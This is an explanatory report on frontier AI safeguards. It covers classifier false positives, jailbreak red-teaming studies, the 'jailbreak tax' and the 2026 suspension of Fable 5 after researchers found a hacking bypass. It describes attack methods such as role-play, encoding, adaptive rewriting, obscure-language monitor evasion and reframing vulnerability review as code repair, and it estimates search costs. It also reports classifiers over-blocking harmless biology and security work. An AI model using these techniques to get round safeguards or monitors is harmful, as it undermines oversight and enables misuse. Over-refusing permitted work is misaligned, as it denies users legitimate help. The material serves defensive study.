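Biology offers the clearest evidence of how many blocks were unnecessary. Anthropic chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the August update reduced biology-related hand-overs by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally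 triggers on harmful and dual-use research. If that is right, most of the earlier hand-overs were unnecessary, such as those for questions about symptoms and lab results. Most requests about virology, toxicology and drug design are still blocked.

Anthropic charges for some requests that its biology classifier refuses before the model produces any output, but not for those that its cyber classifier refuses at that stage. It says false-positive rates were lowest in the categories it charges for, as of September 2026, so the cyber classifier must have had a higher rate than the biology classifier. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for cyber requests on Fable 5.1, whose safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more readily than Opus 5's.

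OpenAI's published tests show the same trade-off. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent the safeguarded models a set of biology requests that it thought they should refuse and a set of harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the first set, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. These rates come from chosen test questions, so they don't show how many real users OpenAI wrongly blocks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the company's checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no direct connection to cybersecurity.

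### When layers fail together

A service might have two safeguards, either of which can block a request, and each of which misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, of attacks. Independence means that each safeguard is equally likely to miss an attack whether or not the other misses it.

That is often unrealistic. In general, the share of attacks that get through is the first safeguard's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the attacks the first missed. If the second misses half of those, 5% of all attacks get through. If it misses all of them, 10% get through and the second safeguard adds nothing. This can happen when both safeguards have learned from similar examples and so miss the same attacks. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely, though separate training cannot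 guarantee independence.

Fable 5's second classifier sees only what the probe flags, so an attack that gets past the probe gets past both, and the two are not separate safeguards in this sense. If each stage missed 10% of the attacks it saw, the probe would let through 10% of all attacks and the second classifier another 9%, for a total of 19%. Requiring both stages to flag a request does reduce false alarms. If each stage independently flagged 10% of harmless requests, the pair would block only 1% of them, compared with 19% if either stage could block alone. The probe should therefore flag generously, since the second classifier can clear harmless requests. Refusal training is closer to a real second layer, because the model can refuse a request that the classifiers have passed.

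A safeguard's average success rate is also less reassuring because attackers can search for a technique that works and reuse it until the provider notices. Even without such a technique, small chances of success add up over many attempts, just as the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who hold a model's weights. Providers can reduce these risks by banning accounts, which limits how often a person can try, and by patching weaknesses, which limits how long a technique remains useful.

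### What depends on the provider

Etay Maor, a vice president at the security company Cato Networks, told SC Media that "the capabilities are in the model and the protections are layered on top". Every safeguard described here is layered on top except refusal training, which is built into the model's weights.

| Safeguard | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Does it depend on the provider running the model? |
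|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes, with a stricter setting for risky accounts | No, but whoever holds the weights can alter it |
| First check | A probe screens all traffic for hacking | Several classifiers screen all conversations | Yes |
| Second check | A language model examines what the probe flags | A safety reasoner examines what the classifiers flag | Yes |
| Response to a flagged request | Usually a hand-over to an Opus model in apps; refusal by default in the API | Block | Yes |
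| Detection across requests | 30-day retention, with exceptions for some businesses | Account monitoring; a zero-retention system in testing | Yes |
| Patches | New classifiers for all users | New safeguards for all users | Yes, if they are to reach everyone |

Any copy of Fable 5 produces the activations that the probe checks. But someone who obtained the weights would decide whether to connect a probe, and an attacker would have no reason to.

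## How hard hosted safeguards are to break

Researchers measure how strong safeguards are by attacking them. The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model complies with under a given attack. Testers also look for universal jailbreaks, reusable techniques that work on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or hacking. The library reader's quiz was a narrow jailbreak because it unlocked only one answer. It would be universal if rewriting any forbidden question as a quiz got an answer.

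Universal jailbreaks matter most for long tasks. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If an attacker needed a new jailbreak for each exchange, the effort required would rise steeply and the results would be worse, so the company concentrates on blocking techniques that work repeatedly.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

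In May 2024 the UK government's AI Safety Institute reported that the models it tested complied with nearly all harmful requests when its staff used simple attacks. Several companies have since added classifiers and other monitors to their hosted models, so that result is now mainly of historical interest.

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, which had taken that name the same year, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, covering two years of work on more than 30 systems. Working with the leading companies, institute staff posed as attackers and found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they tested.

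The institute compared how long it took to break the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The earlier system took an expert 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. The later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new technique. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. But it didn't name the systems, which may come from different companies, so the comparison doesn't show that safeguards in general became 40 times stronger in six months.

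Biology is also one of the best-defended domains. The institute often found it much easier to break the same model's safeguards on other subjects, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. Even among very recent systems, some could be broken with basic, widely available techniques, while others took specialists many hours.

To check whether more capable models are better at recognising attacks, the institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with the average success rate of attacks from a public competition. It found an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. The competition concerned AI agents, so the figure may not carry over exactly to questions about biology. Still, it gives developers little reason to expect safeguards to improve automatically as models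 become more capable. The institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort companies put into their defences and which of their systems they choose to protect.

A model's capability can even help an attacker. If a strong model understands an obscure language and the weaker model monitoring it does not, the attacker can use that language to have a harmful conversation with the strong model undetected.

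### Four models under the same attacks

The institute kept its results anonymous, so customers and regulators could not use them to compare products. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, published a comparison that named the models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

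The team started with 67 building blocks for attacks, most of them adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. They include role-play, false claims of authority, disguised text and scripted follow-up messages. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, of which the team tried 1,500. Software assembled 1,000 of these attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500 based on what tends to work. Every attack followed a fixed script, because adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers, cost too much to run on this scale.

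The 360 harmful requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and hacking, with 72 requests in each domain. Half were technical requests that the team considered dangerous whatever the stated motive, and outside specialists reviewed these. In the other half, the harmful purpose was plain.

Trying every attack on every request and every model would have taken more than two million conversations, so the team tested in three rounds. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's requests, or 54 of the 72. An attack with a true success rate of 75% would fail the first round less than 3% of the time, so this method should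 have missed few universal attacks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average spend per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |

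The table counts an attack if it was universal in at least one domain. Expertise made a large difference against the weaker models. About 6% of random attacks on Grok were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the figures were 2% and 46%. The expert used the same building blocks as the software and did best in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. The expert found no universal attacks against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

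Timm and colleagues also tested some older models and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. The expert's attacks produced ten biology jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and none against its successor, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they produced at least as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3. This fits the UK institute's view that safeguards improve where a company works on them, not simply because a model is newer.

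Because there were so many answers to grade, three automated graders scored whether each answer complied, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. People checked 600 answers and agreed with the software on 89% of them. The software wrongly counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

Because an attack must reach a 75% threshold to pass, those misses can hide attacks that work. If the graders missed 23.6% of successes at random, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76% and barely pass. In biology the graders missed a third of real jailbreaks, so the same attack would score about 67% and fail. The misses can't be spread that evenly, since some attacks on Grok 4.3 did pass in biology. Still, the random search's failure to find biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro is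 weak evidence that their biology safeguards are sound, because the graders may have missed attacks that worked.

The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look more reliable. People checked 100 random answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review found no real jailbreaks that the software had missed. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after Anthropic had patched the weakness that Amazon's researchers found in June, so the Fable 5 result applies to the repaired safeguards.

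### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI calculated its headline figures by dividing what it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The average for Grok was $58, or $24 for hacking alone. A jailbreak had to be universal in only one domain to count towards the $58, and no attack on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology. The technical results therefore don't support the claim in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain tested.

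An average like this also differs from what an attacker would pay, because someone who needs only one jailbreak can stop after finding it, and ten jailbreaks may be minor variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues therefore estimate, in an appendix, the cost for an attacker who tries candidates one by one. The attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. A promising candidate gets a longer test of 103 requests in total, enough to distinguish a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes.

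The expected cost is roughly the price of an attempt times the average number of attempts per candidate times the number of candidates tried, corrected for near-duplicates. In an invented example, each attempt costs 40 cents, one candidate in ten passes the short test, and one in 50 is universal.

1. Every candidate needs eight attempts, and one in ten needs another 95. The average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, which cost $7.
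2. The attacker can expect to go through 50 candidates, at a cost of $350.
3. If near-duplicates mean that there are effectively only half as many distinct jailbreaks to find, the estimate doubles to $700.

An attacker who skipped the short test would pay $41.20 for 103 attempts on each candidate, and the search would cost $2,060 before the correction.

Using this method, Timm and colleagues estimate that breaking Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 in the four domains where attacks succeeded. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range is $307 to $581. The models rank in the same order as they do by the simple average, but the domains change order. Hacking goes from Grok's cheapest domain to the most expensive of the four. One likely reason is that this method discounts near-duplicates and attacks that barely reach the threshold.

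If no candidate succeeds, the measured success rate is zero and the estimated cost is infinite. The team instead used the rule of three, a statistical shortcut. When *n* independent tries all fail, the true success rate *p* is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 1,000 failures, this puts the success rate below three in 1,000, so an attacker should expect to try at least 333 attacks. Fully testing 333 attacks at $41.20 each, as in the example, would cost about $13,700. The published bound is $14,200.

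This is a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could spend much less. Even if only three attacks in 1,000 worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100. The bound also applies only to attacks built from the same pool of techniques.

The $14,200 figure also doesn't measure the strength of any particular model. Timm and colleagues give the same figure for every model and domain without a jailbreak, including Grok's biology safeguards, although their formula allows for differences in price. They also give it both for attackers who use the short test and for those who don't, even though the test should make failures much cheaper. In the example, dropping 333 candidates after eight attempts each would cost only about $1,070. The $14,200 is best treated as a rough indication that this kind of search is much less productive against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6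 Sol than against the other two.

All the estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they leave out the work of building it. They also don't account for the chance that the provider will ban the account before the search succeeds. This risk matters less if the attacker can easily open new accounts.

### Expert attacks on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The UK institute broke safeguards on two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the institute's testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for hacking. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent. The Decoder reports the same, based on the institute's own findings.

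OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The institute could not check whether the final version held because OpenAI had given it a wrongly configured copy. Other outside testers attacked the final version, and OpenAI says it blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks they had found and verified. FAR.AI tested the public model later, so its failure to find a universal jailbreak doesn't contradict the institute's earlier success.

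The institute tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, reporting jailbreaks that OpenAI then tried to fix. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each reported technique, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

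OpenAI had already searched for such weaknesses itself, using automated attacks on GPT-5.6 that took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip. With the safeguards on, the best universal jailbreak from this search initially let the model complete 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a test of hacking skill. After further changes, it completed none. This is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found, but human experts still found others.

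The institute's testers had more access than an ordinary attacker would. As they worked, they could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, and the classifiers' results. An ordinary attacker may learn only that the system blocked a request, and has to guess which layer blocked it and why. In earlier tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI also gave the institute models with some guardrails removed, and switched off selected protections so that testers could examine the others separately.

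This access makes the testing more useful to OpenAI because it exposes weaknesses quickly. Criminals may not have the same access, so "within hours" is not an estimate of how long they would need. The finding still matters because a skilled attacker without special access might find the same technique more slowly. A finished jailbreak may also work for people who could never have developed it, if they obtain it before the provider patches the weakness.

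FAR.AI's testers, by contrast, used the ordinary APIs, followed fixed scripts and never asked the models to carry out a long task. Their results show which products resist common techniques that an attacker can assemble with few resources, while the UK institute's results show what skilled people can still do when they study one system closely. A provider can pass FAR.AI's test and fail the institute's, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5.6.

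How well safeguards hold also depends on the subject of the request. Outside experts who attacked GPT-5.5's biology safeguards got the model itself to comply, but a classifier caught the most serious jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult examples, GPT-5.6's monitoring system flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk hacking cases. The UK AI Security Institute suggests this is because subjects with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend without hindering honest users, and hacking has many legitimate uses.

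### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made the model itself harder to jailbreak in its next major release. Shortly before the launch in September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests with hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons like this can make the newest model look more resistant than it is. OpenAI's standard jailbreak tests use prompts designed to defeat earlier models, although half of them come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use in training Astra.

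Four private organisations also tried to jailbreak Astra, with some information about which safeguards had blocked them. According to OpenAI's system card, none found a jailbreak that met the company's criteria, which required a technique to get forbidden help from the model while leaving it able to do the relevant tasks well. That is a sensible definition of a serious jailbreak, but it's strict enough that some attempts may have produced harmful answers without qualifying.

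OpenAI's own searches found new techniques that got Astra to help develop exploits. Jailbreaks already known from earlier models did not produce a successful exploit. The company's testers could see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules. One measured part of the automated testing used about 200,000 chip-hours, not counting the models that generated the attacks. OpenAI says it has since added protections against the new techniques.

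Astra appears harder to break than GPT-5.6, though OpenAI commissioned the outside tests and chose what to publish about them. The system card does not include a test of Astra by the UK institute, which broke the safeguards of the two previous models. Without that test, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from better safeguards and how much from different testers. OpenAI expects any model of this kind to have some universal jailbreaks, and says it aims to make them slow and difficult to find.

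### Attacks that adapt

Unlike a fixed script, an attacker can learn from a refusal. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, first published in June 2026, Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested how much this matters for Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. Franco used 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from malware and child safety to copyright and financial advice. An open-weight model without safeguards acted as the attacker, so no human expert had to write the prompts.

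In the strongest method, the attacking model wrote several versions of a request, then used the replies to drop the weakest versions and develop the rest. Another method reframed each request once, using ordinary persuasion, and did not adapt to the reply. Methods that disguised the request, such as by encoding the text or splitting it up, did not adapt either. When an attempt seemed to work, five models from different companies rated the answer, and Franco counted it as a jailbreak only if at least four rated it harmful.

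| Attack method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One attempt at persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search and persuasion combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Adaptive search was far more effective than static disguises, which almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models. Most successful adaptive attacks worked within the first one or two rounds of rewriting, and further rounds added little. The adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out can therefore work on a model like Fable 5.

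Franco's 5% success rate against Fable 5 is compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find any universal jailbreak. Franco's attacking model rewrote its prompt for each request, so each success produced one harmful answer, with no guarantee that the same wording would work again. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal only if a single technique worked on 75% of the requests in a domain. Franco also tested many subjects, such as insults and trademark misuse, that Anthropic's classifiers for hacking and biology are not meant to cover. On hacking requests, adaptive search and persuasion together succeeded 0.28% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 9.24% against Opus 4.8.

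Part of Fable 5's advantage came from answering less often. It replied in 56% of attempts, while Opus 4.8 replied in 91%. Among the attempts that got a reply, adaptive search succeeded about equally often against both, at 9.7% and 10.1%. Franco concludes that Fable 5's lead under adaptive search comes mostly from declining to engage. But for preventing misuse, an empty reply is a success. If Anthropic's classifiers caused some of the empty replies, excluding those replies also excludes the effect of a safeguard the test was supposed to measure.

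Surprisingly, the newer Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5. The success rate of a single persuasion attempt against it was about 18 times higher, and requests about psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time across the two methods. Fable 5.1 also replied more often, in 76% of attempts, but that doesn't explain the gap. When Franco counted only the attempts that got a reply, persuasion still worked 9.5% of the time, compared with 0.7% for Fable 5.

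Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may have raised its jailbreak rates, and did not have people check the judges' verdicts on a large scale. Fable 5 had the lowest rate however many judges had to agree. The order of Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 was less certain, since Opus 4.8 had the highest rate when one or two votes were enough. The study's exact figures are therefore less reliable than its finding that a newer version can be easier to jailbreak in some areas.

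The decline also varied by domain. Under adaptive search, Fable 5.1's rate on child-safety requests was about half that of Fable 5. On hacking requests, Fable 5.1's combined rate for adaptive search and persuasion was 1.17%, higher than Fable 5's but still about an eighth of Opus 4.8's. Anthropic had reduced false alarms in Fable 5.1 while keeping a wide safety margin for hacking, and most of the new weaknesses appeared in subjects outside that margin. A good result for one version may not hold for the next, so a provider that relaxes or retrains its safeguards needs to test each domain again.

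## What a successful jailbreak gives the attacker

An attack success rate is a poor measure of how much the answers help the attacker. An answer may contain only what a search engine would have found, or it may be wrong because the trick that got past the safeguards also made the model less accurate. A developer that learns of a jailbreak therefore has to work out which requests it works on and how good the answers are.

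### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic adds a third class to narrow and universal jailbreaks, the minor jailbreak, which gets an answer only from inside the safety margin. Suppose the library wants to protect the endings of its detective novels and, to leave a safety margin, tells the chatbot not to discuss the plots at all. In a minor jailbreak, the reader tricks the chatbot into naming a victim who dies early in the book, which breaks the rule but doesn't reveal the ending. A narrow harmful jailbreak would reveal the murderer in one novel, and a universal one would reveal the ending of any novel in the library.

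Anthropic typically rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as low to moderate in severity, because what the attacker can do next is limited. But a single answer can occasionally do a lot of damage, for example if it reveals an unknown flaw in software that millions of people use.

The number of minor jailbreaks also depends on how wide a safety margin the developer sets. A model with a narrow margin might answer a request that a model with a wider margin would refuse, so there would be no jailbreak to report. A cautious developer can therefore expect more reports of minor jailbreaks than a careless one.

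### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A jailbreak can make a model perform worse, a drop that researchers call the "jailbreak tax". In 2025 Nikolić and colleagues found that it ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the attack. Because the tax isn't reliably high, developers can't count on it as an extra safeguard.

In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it still applies to stronger models by trying 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models (*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*). Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards. Nineteen of the 28 hid the request in some kind of code, and the others used methods such as role-play and fake instructions.

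The models answered multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology, from five benchmarks. The questions were harmless, so the team could compare each model's accuracy with and without a jailbreak. A determined attacker would try several ways of asking a question, so the team tried ten and kept the best score for each combination of model, jailbreak and benchmark.

If accuracy falls from *A* to *B*, the absolute loss is *A* − *B*, in percentage points, and the relative loss is (*A* − *B*)/*A*. For example, the small model Haiku 4.5 fell from 64.6% to an average of 39.1% on GPQA Diamond, an absolute loss of 25.5 points and a relative loss of 39.5%. The table compares Haiku with the strongest model in the study, Opus 4.6 set to its maximum thinking effort.

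| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5: normal → jailbroken | Relative loss | Opus 4.6: normal → jailbroken | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.5% |
| WMDP Bio (biological knowledge) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.3% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory methods) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
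| CloningScenarios (planning DNA work) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 24.5% |
| Average loss | 20.4 points | 33.1% | 7.1 points | 7.7% |

Most of Opus 4.6's performance loss comes from CloningScenarios. On the other four benchmarks, its relative loss averages about 3.5%. Even when jailbroken, it beat Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model tested without a jailbreak, on all five. An attacker who can jailbreak the strongest model therefore does better than one who uses a weaker model normally.

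Guessing makes the difference between the two models' losses look smaller than it is. GPQA questions have four options, so random answers would score 25%. Haiku lost 25.5 of the 39.6 points it had scored above that level (64%), while Opus lost 5.1 of 67.4 (8%).

The weaker models often failed because they couldn't read the code. Opus 4.5 deciphered several codes that Haiku could not. Losses also tended to be larger when a jailbreak added more text and when questions needed reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the relative loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12% on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall. Zhu and colleagues consider the link with reasoning only suggestive, because five benchmarks are too few to establish it.

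Most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so it matters less in practice if they reduce a model's accuracy only slightly. However, the strongest automated attack in the study evaded the classifiers on at least 92% of harmful test requests and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%.

Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary test, the team gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained to help without refusing. The model worked as an agent that could search the web and delegate work to copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, to about 35%, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. The same model lost 8–15% on the question-and-answer benchmarks.

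The 40% figure could be too high or too low for real attacks. The team adapted the jailbreaks to agents fairly crudely, and a skilled attacker might preserve more of the model's ability. But the agents that were supposed to work in code used ordinary language in roughly a quarter to three quarters of their turns, and a real monitor could have caught them in those turns.

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. A developer that wants to count on jailbreaks reducing a model's ability should measure the loss for the particular model, jailbreak and task. The evidence comes from one family of models and from harmless questions, so the exact percentages may not apply to weapons work or to other companies' models, but the advice doesn't depend on them. The advice also goes against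 Anthropic's interest, because a high tax would have made its models easier to defend.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government restricted Fable 5 within days of its release because of a disputed jailbreak. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June 2026, after more than 1,000 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. By 11 June, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around the model's hacking safeguards.

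Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who has given the fullest public description of it. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* explains that the researchers collected open-source code with known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

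Amazon told Anthropic about the finding and, soon afterwards, the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials on another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

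The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and described the danger only as a national security threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. US export rules treat the transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone by about 10 p.m.

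### What the government said

Lutnick gave a broader reason for the directive than the jailbreak. He warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). That would explain why the directive included Mythos 5, whose users had little to gain from a way around Fable 5's safeguards because their version already had some of those safeguards lifted.

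David Sacks, a White House adviser, blamed Anthropic for the outcome. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports his account that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Another official called export controls "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated and shown a "lack of seriousness". An official also said other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not reach the bar Mythos had set.

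In July members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He also said there had been no interagency review and that the rules did not require one. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, as the office that assesses models.

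These statements are about Anthropic's conduct and the power of its models. They contain little information about what the jailbreak produced, so outsiders could not check whether it justified the directive.

### What Anthropic said

On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the technique as narrow. The company had reviewed a demonstration that revealed a few minor, already known flaws, and had found that other public models could discover them without a bypass. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

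Anthropic had warned at launch that testers would probably find jailbreaks. It planned to keep them narrow or expensive, and to use monitoring to detect and stop the ones that worked. By that standard, a narrow bypass did not mean its safeguards had failed.

Anthropic's account on 30 June added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which is closer to an attack than a repair is. Anthropic had since repeated the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, all found the same flaws. All eight models tested on the exploit, including the small Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

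### What outsiders concluded

Moussouris agreed with Anthropic and went further, arguing that the technique was not a bypass at all because defenders need a model that can repair code and test the repair. She thought Anthropic could not remove that ability without making the model worse for defence.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Fable 5 was good at finding flaws, but that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Kimi could do similar work. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, criticised the lack of clear rules and questioned the administration's motives. Export-control specialists doubted that the Commerce Department had the authority to impose the controls,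 since its regulations do not cover remote access to a model.

This support for Anthropic was less independent than readers might assume from the number of signatures. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, and wrote that colleagues who signed the letter had not seen it. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, though she told The Atlantic that it was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). The signatories knew a great deal about what AI models can do in general, but had to rely on her and Anthropic for the details of this case.

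The main counterargument, from Kahn (2026) in *‘Fix this code’*, is that a model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same process to find weaknesses in someone else's code.

### The fix and the return

Anthropic's engineers began meeting officials in Washington within days. By the end of June the company had trained its new classifier to block the reported technique. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the testing body Kessler named as the government's source of expertise, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and called both extraordinarily strong.

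The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. In late June OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

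The new classifier probably adds little protection against the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8, which takes over blocked requests in its apps, could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. The classifier therefore hinders an attacker only if Opus 4.8's safeguards also stop the request, or if the technique would also have worked on harder problems.

The classifier's extra false alarms affect ordinary programmers. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos and will have to defend themselves with a model that keeps routing their work to a weaker one. She also fears that other American companies will make their safeguards oversensitive to avoid similar treatment.

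### Rating a jailbreak's severity

During the dispute, the company and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

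Evaluators score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets, while ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. If the capability gain is zero, evaluators stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy to use or well known it is.

The draft measures capability gain against the tools that exist at the time. It gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects it, so a jailbreak that led the model to do exactly the same thing would score zero.

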